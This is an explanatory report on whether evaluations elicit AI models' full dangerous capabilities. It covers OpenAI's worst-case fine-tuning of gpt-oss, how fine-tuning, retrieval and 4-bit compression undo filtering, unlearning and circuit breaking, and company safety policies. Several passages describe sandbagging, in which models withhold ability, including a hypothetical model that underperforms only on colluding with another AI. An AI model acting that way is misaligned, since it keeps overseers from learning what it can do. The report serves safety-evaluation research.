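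Mildly filtering training data may have no measurable effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss the same training to stop refusals as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had trained without this reduction. The two models then performed similarly on biology.

### Supplying the missing text

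Retrieval can provide the missing knowledge without further training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on scientific abstracts and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, although filtering had removed such material from their training data.

This was partly by design, since every abstract contained the answer and the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who read it. The experiment shows that filtering can't keep a model from using a fact it is given, but not that the model could find the right document itself or combine many documents into a working plan. Those abilities depend more on general skill, which the filter left intact.

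Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. But no defence withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together, probably because fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking and the abstract then supplied the knowledge that filtering had removed. As with Project Naptime and repeated attempts, the combination achieved what neither component did alone.

#### Browsing in developers' evaluations

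Web browsing is the most common form of retrieval in developers' own tests. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says the company tested its research agent with and without browsing to find the highest capability it could. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier work showed that browsing substantially improves scores on biological risk evaluations.

Browsing can raise a model's score because the model finds a technical fact that would also help a real attacker, or because it finds the answer to the test question. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls finding the answer contamination, because the score then exaggerates the model's ability to solve the problem on its own. The coding agents in Liu and Han's early runs similarly downloaded published repairs.

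In that system card, OpenAI marked the evaluations it knew or suspected were contaminated and, where relevant, plotted only results without browsing. This avoids an inflated score, but ChatGPT agent can always browse, so those plots show a configuration that no user has. That may be acceptable for a test of reasoning, but when the threshold concerns helping a novice, it leaves out a tool the novice would certainly use.

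A better solution is to let the model look up background knowledge, as an attacker would, while preventing it from finding the answers, though this takes more work. For the gpt-oss study, OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking challenges. It also had biologists write questions about laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online.

Browsing can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% while OpenAI's o3 with browsing scored 95.4%. OpenAI read the answers and found cases where ChatGPT agent's more thorough research had exposed possible errors in the answer key.

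Readers often can't see how developers handled these choices. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent company reports and found that none had a well-developed account of elicitation conditions. Without those details, a reader may not know whether a low biology score came from a model that could search the web.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

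OpenAI planned to let anyone download gpt-oss, so it would not be able to stop people from retraining the model or take it back. Before the release in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

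The team trained one version on biological tasks with a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser. Both were also trained not to refuse requests. The team compared them with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The team also compared the biology version with three leading open models.

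In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially on many tests. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main evaluations and did worse on the other three. Its average on separate tests by SecureBio was similar to o3's. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to browsing and to the model no longer refusing, but they don't give a separate figure for each.

Hacking-specific training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and the score remained below o3's. No model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints. The fine-tuned model could browse but didn't try to in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. The extra training added little because it did not fix the general weaknesses behind most of the model's mistakes, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning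 a promising approach too early.

The team also tried several ways of getting more from the model:

- In biology, several copies answered each multiple-choice question and the most common answer won. This did not raise the scores.
- In hacking, fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model brought no improvement.
- A scaffold that let the model choose among several possible next actions produced only minor gains.
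- Repeated attempts helped slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

An attacker searching public code for flaws could make hundreds of attempts, but that many attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing risk, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. The results are much stronger evidence than a test of the released version alone would have been, because OpenAI identified the change attackers were most likely to make and made it itself, using some of the best training methods available.

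The null results apply only to the methods the team tried. The team spent extra computing on many separate answers, through voting and repeated attempts, whereas AISI later saw large gains from letting an agent continue a single attempt for longer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and small datasets, and that more specialised hacking tools might have helped. They also say that putting back the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out, which they did not do, could have produced further gains.

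The comparison with o3 doesn't establish how far gpt-oss was from the threshold, particularly in biology. A model that scores below o3 is below the threshold if o3 is, but the scores don't show how close o3 was to it. In July 2025, weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT agent, from the same family as o3, as High in biology. It had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. If a related model with better tools was close enough to warrant that precaution, a modest gain from a technique that Wallace and colleagues had not tried might have mattered for gpt-oss.

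The comparison with other open models errs in the opposite direction. OpenAI did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it probably was.

The hacking result is also already out of date, because it depended on weaknesses that newer agents have largely overcome. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both hacking and biology (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). An agent that manages its time well and follows through on good ideas might gain much more from training on hacking than gpt-oss did. A developer releasing an open model now would have to repeat the experiment on that model.

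## How often supposedly inert components have added capability

Most evaluators cannot test a model as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss. They try a few components and have to guess about the rest, so it would help to know how often components treated as inert have turned out to be active. No one appears to have published such a count. The closest substitutes are a survey of techniques that worked and some large studies that varied one or two components, most of which did not record what anyone had expected.

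### What a count would need

Counting how often this has happened would require, for each case, a published result from a configuration in which some component was absent, fixed or capped, and a later test of the same model on the same tasks with that component changed. It would also require evidence of what evaluators expected before the second test, because a gain that everybody foresaw is not a failed assumption. Tests that found no gain would have to be included too, since a rate can't be calculated without them.

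Evidence of what researchers expected is the hardest to find. Starace registered predictions before running the GAIA study, which is unusual. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to estimate such gains before planned experiments, and warned that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork. In most cases, the only evidence is a remark in the original evaluation or the surprise of the people who ran the second test.

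The table lists the main cases from the preceding sections, with effects in percentage points unless stated otherwise. It omits the password-locked models because the researchers had hidden the ability themselves.

| Component | Change | Effect on score | Same model? | Unexpected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools and room to reason on hacking puzzles (Project Naptime) | +69 in one attempt | Yes | Yes |
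| Tools | Removing file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code | At most one task | Yes | Unknown |
| Scaffold and tools | School-level hacking challenges (Palisade Research) | +66 overall, about +33 for GPT-4o | Only for the second figure | Unknown |
| Scaffold and tools | Three scaffolds on GAIA (Starace) | Gaps of up to 28, or 23 if faulty runs count as failures | Yes | Partly |
| Scaffold | Claude Code on CORE-Bench | +36 | Yes | Yes |
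| Scaffold | Claude Code and Codex in METR's tests | No significant gain | Yes | Yes, to critics |
| Scaffold | Three scaffolds on command-line tasks (Vats and Golev) | 0 to 8, not significant | Yes | Unknown |
| Scaffold | Three scaffolds on software bugs (Liu and Han) | At most 5 in 8 of 12 comparisons | Yes | Unknown |
| Scoring | More consistent crash detection in Meta's test | +16 | Yes | Unknown |
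| Budget | 10 million to 100 million tokens in simulated attacks | Up to 59% (relative) | Yes | Yes |
| Budget | Higher caps on mathematics and academic questions | About +12 | Yes | Unknown |
| Budget | Higher caps on medical, software and command-line tasks | +0.3 to +1.3 | Yes | Unknown |
| Budget | Four times the tokens for Claude Code (METR) | Barely any | Yes | Unknown |
| Fine-tuning | gpt-oss on biology, including training not to refuse | From 0 to over 20% | Yes | No |
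| Fine-tuning | gpt-oss on hacking | Within the margin of error | Yes | Unknown |
| Fine-tuning | Protein models on the data their developers had filtered out | Almost full recovery | Yes | Unknown |
| Fine-tuning | Filtered language models, up to 10,000 steps | Little recovery | Yes | Unknown |
| Compression | Unlearned models stored at 4 bits | +62 in knowledge retained | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval | Browsing by gpt-oss in hacking tests | Helped in 4% of attempts | Yes | Unknown |
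| Retrieval | Giving filtered language models the relevant abstract | Large gain | Yes | No |

Four of the 20 rows record a gain that evaluators had reason not to expect, and nine record little or no effect. Neither fraction shows how often these outcomes occur, because the table includes only results that somebody thought worth publishing. Only four rows come close to meeting every requirement: Project Naptime, Claude Code on CORE-Bench, the simulated attacks and METR's null result. Even among these, AISI described the earlier assumption about budgets only in hindsight. In most other rows, one team ran both versions and left no record of what it had expected.

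### Studies that cover many configurations

Published scores for a single model can differ by tens of points. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, capped at 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model scored about 33% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The best public entry known to use the same model had scored 62.2%.

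No single component accounts for this 29-point gap. The best entries typically give the model more tools or more compute, and many have steps written for the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and for writing tests. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a much smaller gap for January 2026, with 55% for simple scaffolds and 66% for the best ones. They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into raising Cybench scores. A small gap in public results may therefore mean only that few people have tried to raise the scores.

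In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested three models, each in three scaffolds, on a corrected 39-task version of CORE-Bench. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's own scaffold, and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex. But CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 100% in it and 92.3% in Claude Code. An evaluator who had checked CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6 would have had no reason to suspect that using it would cut GPT-5.4's score by nearly half.

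The same study weakens one of the surprising results in the table. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code originally led CORE-Agent by 36 points, but on the corrected benchmark it led by only 8 points, or three tasks. The tasks had changed and the reasoning settings differed, so it isn't clear why the lead shrank. Opus 4.5 also scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and another scaffold, OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Equal averages can hide that a scaffold makes particular tasks solvable, which matters if one of those tasks is dangerous.

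*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether an agent's results on a few tasks can predict its full score, using data from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. For agents whose scaffold was absent from the data used to make the predictions, the predictions still ranked about 90% of pairs correctly but explained only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% in the easiest test. That drop matters for capability thresholds because they depend on the score itself, although rankings are enough for choosing a product.

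The scaffolds may not explain the whole drop, because predictions did even worse (54%) when Ndzomga split the agents at random. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had only two scaffolds each. The study doesn't report how often a new scaffold raised a fixed model's score.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. Higher reasoning effort improved accuracy in 15 of 36 comparisons, or 42%. If effort made no difference, chance alone would raise the score in nearly half of the comparisons, so this result gives little sign of a general benefit.

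Newer models seem to benefit more consistently from higher effort. In *RevengeBench* (2026), where models work out the hidden rules behind a game-playing program, higher effort improved GPT-5.5's results in every game and helped more than switching scaffolds did. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that higher effort improved results overall on two coding benchmarks under three scaffolds, but there were plateaus and dips at intermediate settings. An evaluator who compared only two neighbouring settings could easily conclude that effort was inert.

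The largest controlled comparison of scaffolds, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), measured safety scores instead of capability. It ran 60,112 evaluations, testing six models for bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and needless refusals. A ReAct loop and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance. A third scaffold, which split questions into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points. It had dropped the answer options from most of the parts, which turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

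Answer format alone changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. When Gringras kept the format constant and used a scaffold that passed the whole question to the model, the scaffold made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 acceptable answers out of 1,100 with or without the scaffold. On open questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. Gringras scored the two formats differently, so the format effect may come partly from the grading.

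Averages over models can mislead too. With the question-splitting scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the flattery test and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. These results don't transfer directly to hacking or biology, where a tool can let a model do something it otherwise couldn't. But evaluators could use the same method to test a claim that a component is inert.

### Two early estimates

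Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed tools, prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning and ways of choosing among several answers. To compare them, they estimated how much more computing power developers would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing C performs as well with the enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with C′, then

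compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The survey can't show how often such components add capability, because it drew on papers that had introduced successful techniques. Some of its estimates also compare different models. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the survey estimates that adding the tools was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, although the two models also differed in other ways.

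In an experiment by METR (2024) on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, OpenAI's additional training raised GPT-4's score with a basic scaffold from 5% to 30%, about as large an improvement as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts and tools, and trained a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score only to 38%, and the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to increase a model's ability dramatically once competent developers have trained it to work as an agent.

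Project Naptime's much larger gain later that year is compatible with this result, because METR's basic scaffold already let the model run commands and Meta's test did not. METR also pointed out that its tasks weren't particularly dangerous, and that developers might have left more room for easy improvement on tasks they had not trained for.

### How rarely papers disclose the configuration

Most academic papers on language models can't be used to count how often supposedly inert components added capability, because readers can't tell what configuration the researchers tested. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 evaluation papers and obtained the full text of 4,766. They used a DeepSeek model to extract the details and checked its output against papers that both of them had labelled by hand. The figures below come from the September 2026 version of their audit and differ from those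 in earlier versions.

Of the papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether it was on. Researchers described their prompting strategy in 71.9% of full texts, but only 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools mentioned tool use. Researchers who didn't mention tools may often have given the model none, but readers have to guess. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) disclosed every applicable component. That share rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

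Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model version, the dates of testing, reasoning mode and effort, tools and retrieval, the scaffold, prompting, and the number of runs per question. They consider three items essential:

- the exact model version
- the level of capability the paper claims to represent, such as the best models available or one cheaper product
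- whether reasoning was on, if the model has such a mode

They estimate that these would take about two sentences. A separate checklist specification would instead reject papers that omit the model version or testing date, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules.

The checklist would make reruns much easier, but none of its item titles refers to a cap on total tokens or turns, or to what researchers expected an omitted component to add.

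The audit measures whether papers report their settings, so it can't show how many reached wrong conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they don't know whether any undisclosed setting would have changed a paper's result. Even a fully documented paper can be badly wrong if its budget was too small.

### Why published cases mislead

Researchers are more likely to publish surprising gains than null results. A team that adds a debugger and sees no improvement may not write a paper about it. METR published its null result on Claude Code and Codex partly because critics had questioned its scaffolds.

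A weak baseline can make almost any change look powerful. In 2024, METR found that two well-known open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own basic scaffold with the same model. Anyone who started from one of those agents could have reported a large gain just by switching to a basic scaffold. Gains measured this way exaggerate how much careful evaluators miss, although some evaluations, including Meta's, have used weak set-ups.

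Developers also tune scaffolds on the test they are scored on. Nadgir and colleagues describe adjusting prompts, time limits and error handling after seeing where an agent fails. The score then rises partly because the scaffold fits that benchmark's quirks. An attacker can tune a scaffold this way against a target that allows unlimited practice, but probably not against a company's live network.

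Comparisons between different models also cause confusion. To illustrate how poor settings might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor reduce a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. Only three of the steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those also switches to an older model. They disclose this, but a reader who remembers only the first and last scores would greatly overestimate the effect of configuration. They also overstate the results of METR's 2024 experiment when they write that differences in elicitation were much larger than differences between model versions. METR described the gain from OpenAI's training as comparable to a difference between model versions, and found only a small gain from its own scaffolding.

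Reporting the gap between the best and worst configurations exaggerates differences too. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had a random error of 5 points, the best would still beat the worst by about 8 points on average. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o scored 67% with one scaffold and 40% with another. The gap was only four tasks out of 15 and was not statistically significant. Chance alone could move a score by about 13 points between runs.

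Other biases hide real gains. Small studies miss them, and a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve. Researchers may also have compared only mediocre scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose accuracy rose from 71% to 86% when Opus reasoned for longer while writing them. A null result for today's scaffolds therefore doesn't rule out gains from a better one.

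### What frequencies the evidence allows

Switching between two working scaffolds is the change with the most data. With a tolerance of 5 points, scores differed by more than the tolerance in two to four of Liu and Han's 12 comparisons on their larger set. Between the two scaffolds to which Starace gave identical tools, scores differed by more than 5 points for two of five models. In the results from Nadgir and colleagues, eight of nine pairs differed by more than 5 points, although 5 points there is only about two tasks and some pairs also differed in reasoning effort.

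The share of pairs that differ by more than 5 points therefore ranges from 17% to 89%. An evaluator who picked one scaffold from each pair at random would gain by switching in about half of those cases, or 8% to 44% of all pairs. An attacker who tries several scaffolds and keeps the best would succeed more often.

The evidence doesn't justify a percentage for how often tools and room to reason add capability to a model that had neither. The main evidence is Project Naptime's test of four models on one set of puzzles. With a single attempt, two models gained 39 and 69 points, and the other two gained 3 points or less. There is even less evidence on how often specialist tools add capability to a scaffold that already works.

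Higher reasoning effort helped in 42% of comparisons in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and in every game in *RevengeBench*. The true frequency for current models could be anywhere between these and probably depends on the task.

With larger inference budgets, scores on two of AISI's five public benchmarks rose by about 12 points, and scores on the other three rose by less than 2. If those five were a random sample of benchmarks, the share with a gain above 5 points could be anywhere from about 12% to 77%. The evidence is clearer for hacking, where AISI and Irregular both found that scores kept rising well beyond the usual token caps. Evaluators should therefore assume that a cap of a few million tokens lowers recent models' scores on long hacking tasks unless they have shown otherwise. The hacking results come from only two organisations' private task collections, which is too few to estimate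 the percentage of cases in which a larger budget helps.

How often fine-tuning adds capability depends on why the model failed. Evaluators should expect it to restore ability in models that refuse or have undergone unlearning, since it did so readily in most published tests. Results were mixed for protein, genome and text models trained on filtered data. For models that aren't skilled enough, the main evidence is a null result for gpt-oss on hacking, and a single case can't establish a rate.

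There is no defensible estimate of how often retrieval has added capability either, because researchers often can't separate finding useful background from finding the answer to the test. Combinations of components also lack a defensible estimate, because hardly anyone tests them systematically.

Most of these comparisons involved programming, web research or general questions. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, left cybersecurity out of their leaderboard. To estimate how often unexpected gains occur in dangerous capability evaluations, researchers could draw published evaluations at random, ask the evaluators what they expect from changing one component, and then rerun the tests with that change. They would need a fairly large sample, because even if 30 reruns produced no unexpected gains, the true frequency could still be as high as about 10%.

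## From a low score to a judgement of safety

Nobody knows how often evaluators go wrong by treating a component as inert, so they can't defend a low score by quoting a small error rate. They have to argue for each model that the score means what they take it to mean. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The tested configuration scores below the threshold.
2. The tasks stand in for the harm, so a system that fails the tasks would also fail to cause the harm.
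3. No component available to the relevant actor would carry the system past the threshold.
4. The model is not withholding ability.
5. All of this stays true for as long as the model is in use.

The test supports only the first premise, and chance affects even that evidence. If a model scores 20% on 100 tasks with three attempts at each, the standard error is between 2.3 and 4 percentage points, depending on how closely attempts at the same task agree.

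Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* that the tasks can stand in for the harm only if success on them is necessary for causing it. A model that found another route to the same harm could fail every task and still be dangerous.

Evaluators can partly check for withheld ability by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning restored the hidden skills of the locked Llama models described earlier, but only with well-chosen examples. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to respond to sandbagging by either overcoming it or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model would score without it.

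The premises about components and about time rely on the inertness assumption. Both cover configurations that the evaluators have not run, some of which do not exist yet.

### What an attacker could add

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound, because evaluators run only a handful of the very many configurations an attacker could assemble. A model that breaks into a network is capable of doing so, but a model that fails might still succeed with more training or a better scaffold, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited its full capability.

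However, the argument needs only an upper bound on what the relevant actor could draw out of the model, which may be much less than all it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle establish this bound for human misuse if they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. A company can help by giving its evaluators a version of the model without safety training and letting them fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. If the evaluators still can't find a dangerous capability, an attacker with less skill and less access probably can't either.

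The advantages disappear if somebody steals the model's weights or the company publishes them. A judgement about capability therefore depends partly on the company's computer security, which a capability evaluation doesn't measure.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from an AI safety nonprofit, calls this approach human-bounding elicitation. A red team (people who play the attacker) tries to get dangerous results from the model, and the developer treats the team's best result as an upper limit on what real attackers could get. The developer then has to show that the red team is at least as capable as the attackers. The post gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to attempt an attack. They would be a poor stand-in for a state intelligence service.

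A model might also become dangerous without anyone trying to make it so. An agent that works inside a company for months will meet documents, tools and situations that no evaluator created, and some of them might bring out abilities that the test prompts did not. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system that narrowly fails at each part of a task might pick up the missing skill from text it reads while working. Redwood Research uses the term "generalization-bounding elicitation" for putting a limit on such effects. A bigger red team doesn't solve this problem, because there is no person behind the danger whose skill the team could match.

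The developer needs a version of the model that performs at least as dangerously in the test as the deployed model might in use. One option is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow every instruction. That training should remove a general reluctance to do harmful things, because it would show up often and the training would penalise it, but the training might miss a reluctance that affects only a few important tasks.

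Another option is to fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks directly. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten such tasks into five for training and five for testing, and one of the test tasks is secretly colluding with another AI system. If the model underperforms only on collusion, fine-tuning it on the five training tasks may not change that. The developer would record a low score on collusion and might wrongly conclude that the model can't collude.

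Fine-tuning can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts. Training such an agent to imitate the experts might replace a method that suits it with one that doesn't. If fine-tuning on human examples doesn't improve performance, the reason may be that the examples don't suit the agent.

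The two groups disagree most about systems acting on their own. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators of such systems would have to get close to the "true limit" of the model's abilities, and they see no current way to justify claiming that this has been done. Redwood Research treats the matter as a messy empirical question that developers can study through experiments on locked models, but these experiments work only for abilities that somebody can already demonstrate. The premise about components is therefore much easier to support for a novice misusing a hosted model, which people can use only through the company's own service, than for an autonomous agent with abilities that humans lack.

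### How long the judgement lasts

Even if every premise is true on the day a company releases its model, the system may become much more capable over the next year without any change to the weights. People will write better scaffolds, the price of tokens will probably fall, and the company may add new tools. OpenAI accepts this in its framework, where it calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

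No developer could assemble a red team able to invent everything the world's machine-learning researchers will. Redwood Research suggests dividing a model's deployment into short periods and testing the model at the start of each with the techniques available at that point. The red team can read the same publications as the attackers, so it doesn't have to outdo all those researchers.

Retesting works only while the developer controls the model. If a retest reveals a new danger in a hosted model, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. If people have already downloaded the weights, the developer can warn defenders but can't undo the release, so the first judgement has to cover every technique anyone will ever apply to the model.

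Companies that host their models may therefore object to meeting the same standard as those that release weights. Their objection is reasonable, since their margin only has to last until the next test. But retesting protects people only if the company does it, finds the problem before an attacker does, and keeps the weights from being stolen. Anthropic said in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, that it included some headroom in case somebody stole the model in the months after testing or modified it through the company's fine-tuning service.

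A developer of open models can reply that no test could meet such a demand, and that the fair comparison is with models people can already download. OpenAI relied partly on that comparison when it released gpt-oss. The comparison is a reasonable basis for a decision, but it does not show whether a model is below the threshold, because a model can add little to existing risk and still be above the threshold if other models are too.

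### The case for declaring assumptions or halting

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. A developer would have to stop development, and in some cases deployment, if the evaluations revealed an unacceptable danger, if it failed to publish its assumptions, or if the experts found its justifications inadequate.

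They reason that without justified assumptions, a result supports no conclusion beyond the specific tests, so a developer cannot argue from a low score that its model is safe. The developer should supply the argument for safety because it is proposing to build or release the model. They would allow it to withhold details that might give attackers ideas.

Requiring developers to declare and justify their assumptions adds little work and directly addresses the hidden ones. Requiring them to halt if they can't is harder to defend as a general rule. Barnett and Thiergart want the assumptions behind high-risk systems to hold "with very high probability", but think many can't currently be well justified. These include the assumption that precursor abilities will appear well before dangerous ones, which developers rely on when they train a more capable model. Applied strictly, the rule would probably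 stop most frontier work today, whatever the evaluations found. Some people would welcome that, but the reasons for stopping would then have little to do with any particular model's score.

A milder rule is to treat a model as dangerous unless its developer can show otherwise. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to treating a model as having passed a threshold if the company could not make the required case that it hadn't. Anthropic would then have to add stronger safeguards, but there would be no automatic halt.

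OpenAI applied similar reasoning to its Astra model in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the higher of its two thresholds. *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Waiting for positive proof would have delayed the company's response by more than three weeks.

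### Incomplete lists and unrealistic attackers

Declaring assumptions is useful even though no list of components is ever complete, because outsiders can see what is missing from a partial list and add to it. A margin can also cover some of what everybody missed, as Hanford's spare tubes did. Incompleteness is a much more serious problem for a developer whose model is only just below the threshold, since a single overlooked component could then reverse the conclusion.

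Critics also object that maximal elicitation exaggerates the risk. A test might combine expert prompting, fine-tuning, a version of the model that does not refuse requests and a budget of 50 million tokens, whereas a typical criminal would have only the public product and limited patience. Barnett and Thiergart add that the attackers best able to draw out a model's abilities may have little use for them. A state with its own weapons experts might find it easier to work without AI, unless the model exceeded human skill or made attacks possible on a new scale.

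Test tasks can also be easier than real-world tasks. METR found that agents able to complete many hour-long programming tasks still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treats benchmark results as a rough upper estimate of what agents can do in practice. If so, this overestimate partly offsets the underestimate caused by missed elicitation. But METR was writing about agents from 2025 and earlier, so a developer would need to check that tests still overestimate what its own model can do in practice for the harm in question.

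Developers can avoid much of the exaggeration by deciding which actor they mean and then giving the model what that actor could obtain. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and available computing power. A company could report one score for a novice using the public product and another for a well-funded group that has stolen the weights. Readers could then see how much of the danger depends on the stolen weights, which they couldn't tell from a single maximal score.

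### What companies and regulators require

The developers' policies differ in how much they specify. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The table compares these documents with Anthropic's policy of May 2025.

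| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced) | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and scaffolds | Best scaffolds available at the time | Account for scaffolds a realistic attacker could use | No specific rule |
| Refusals | Version that almost never refuses | Version without safety training | No specific rule |
| Fine-tuning | Depends on access; needed if the company will release the weights | At least basic fine-tuning, for example for tool use | No specific rule |
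| Inference budget | Most capable settings, but no number of tokens | Enough to draw conclusions about realistic attackers, but no number | No specific rule |
| Margin | Allow for uncertainty, but no figure | Some headroom, but no figure | No specific rule |
| Retesting | When elicitation techniques or conditions of use change enough | After six months of new techniques, or a fourfold rise in effective compute | Risk reports every three to six months |

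"Effective compute" combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its publicly available models, so the company regularly reviews the evidence on each, but the policy doesn't require it to rerun the tests.

Anthropic's policies used to be more exact. The first version, in 2023, included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer in scale between tested models and a threshold. The company dropped both in October 2024, saying that specific methods can become outdated and that the science could not support a precise buffer.

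At the same time, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its old rules. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. The old rules may well have been too rigid, but they were precise enough for the company to notice where it had fallen short. By 2026 Anthropic was asking for a strong argument that the risk is low, and it said it could not specify in great detail in advance which evaluations would decide the matter. An outsider would find it much harder to show that a company had broken such a rule.

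OpenAI's framework is the most demanding of the three on elicitation, but parts of it rest on inertness assumptions. It sets "indicative thresholds", which are test scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. If a model stays below them, OpenAI's internal safety group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action, even though the framework treats the score as a lower bound. According to a footnote, when OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already judged to be below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. That is probably right in most cases, but 4-bit compression restored much of the knowledge that some models had unlearned, and hardly anyone would have seen a reason to expect this.

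Companies also have to keep their commitments to elicit capabilities well. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argued that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and that there was limited evidence that it did so. The worst-case test of gpt-oss is one clear example of such testing, although OpenAI was about to release that model's weights publicly.

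Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, explicitly discussed a safety buffer, according to Barnett and Thiergart. The buffer was meant to ensure that the company noticed warning signs before a model became dangerous.

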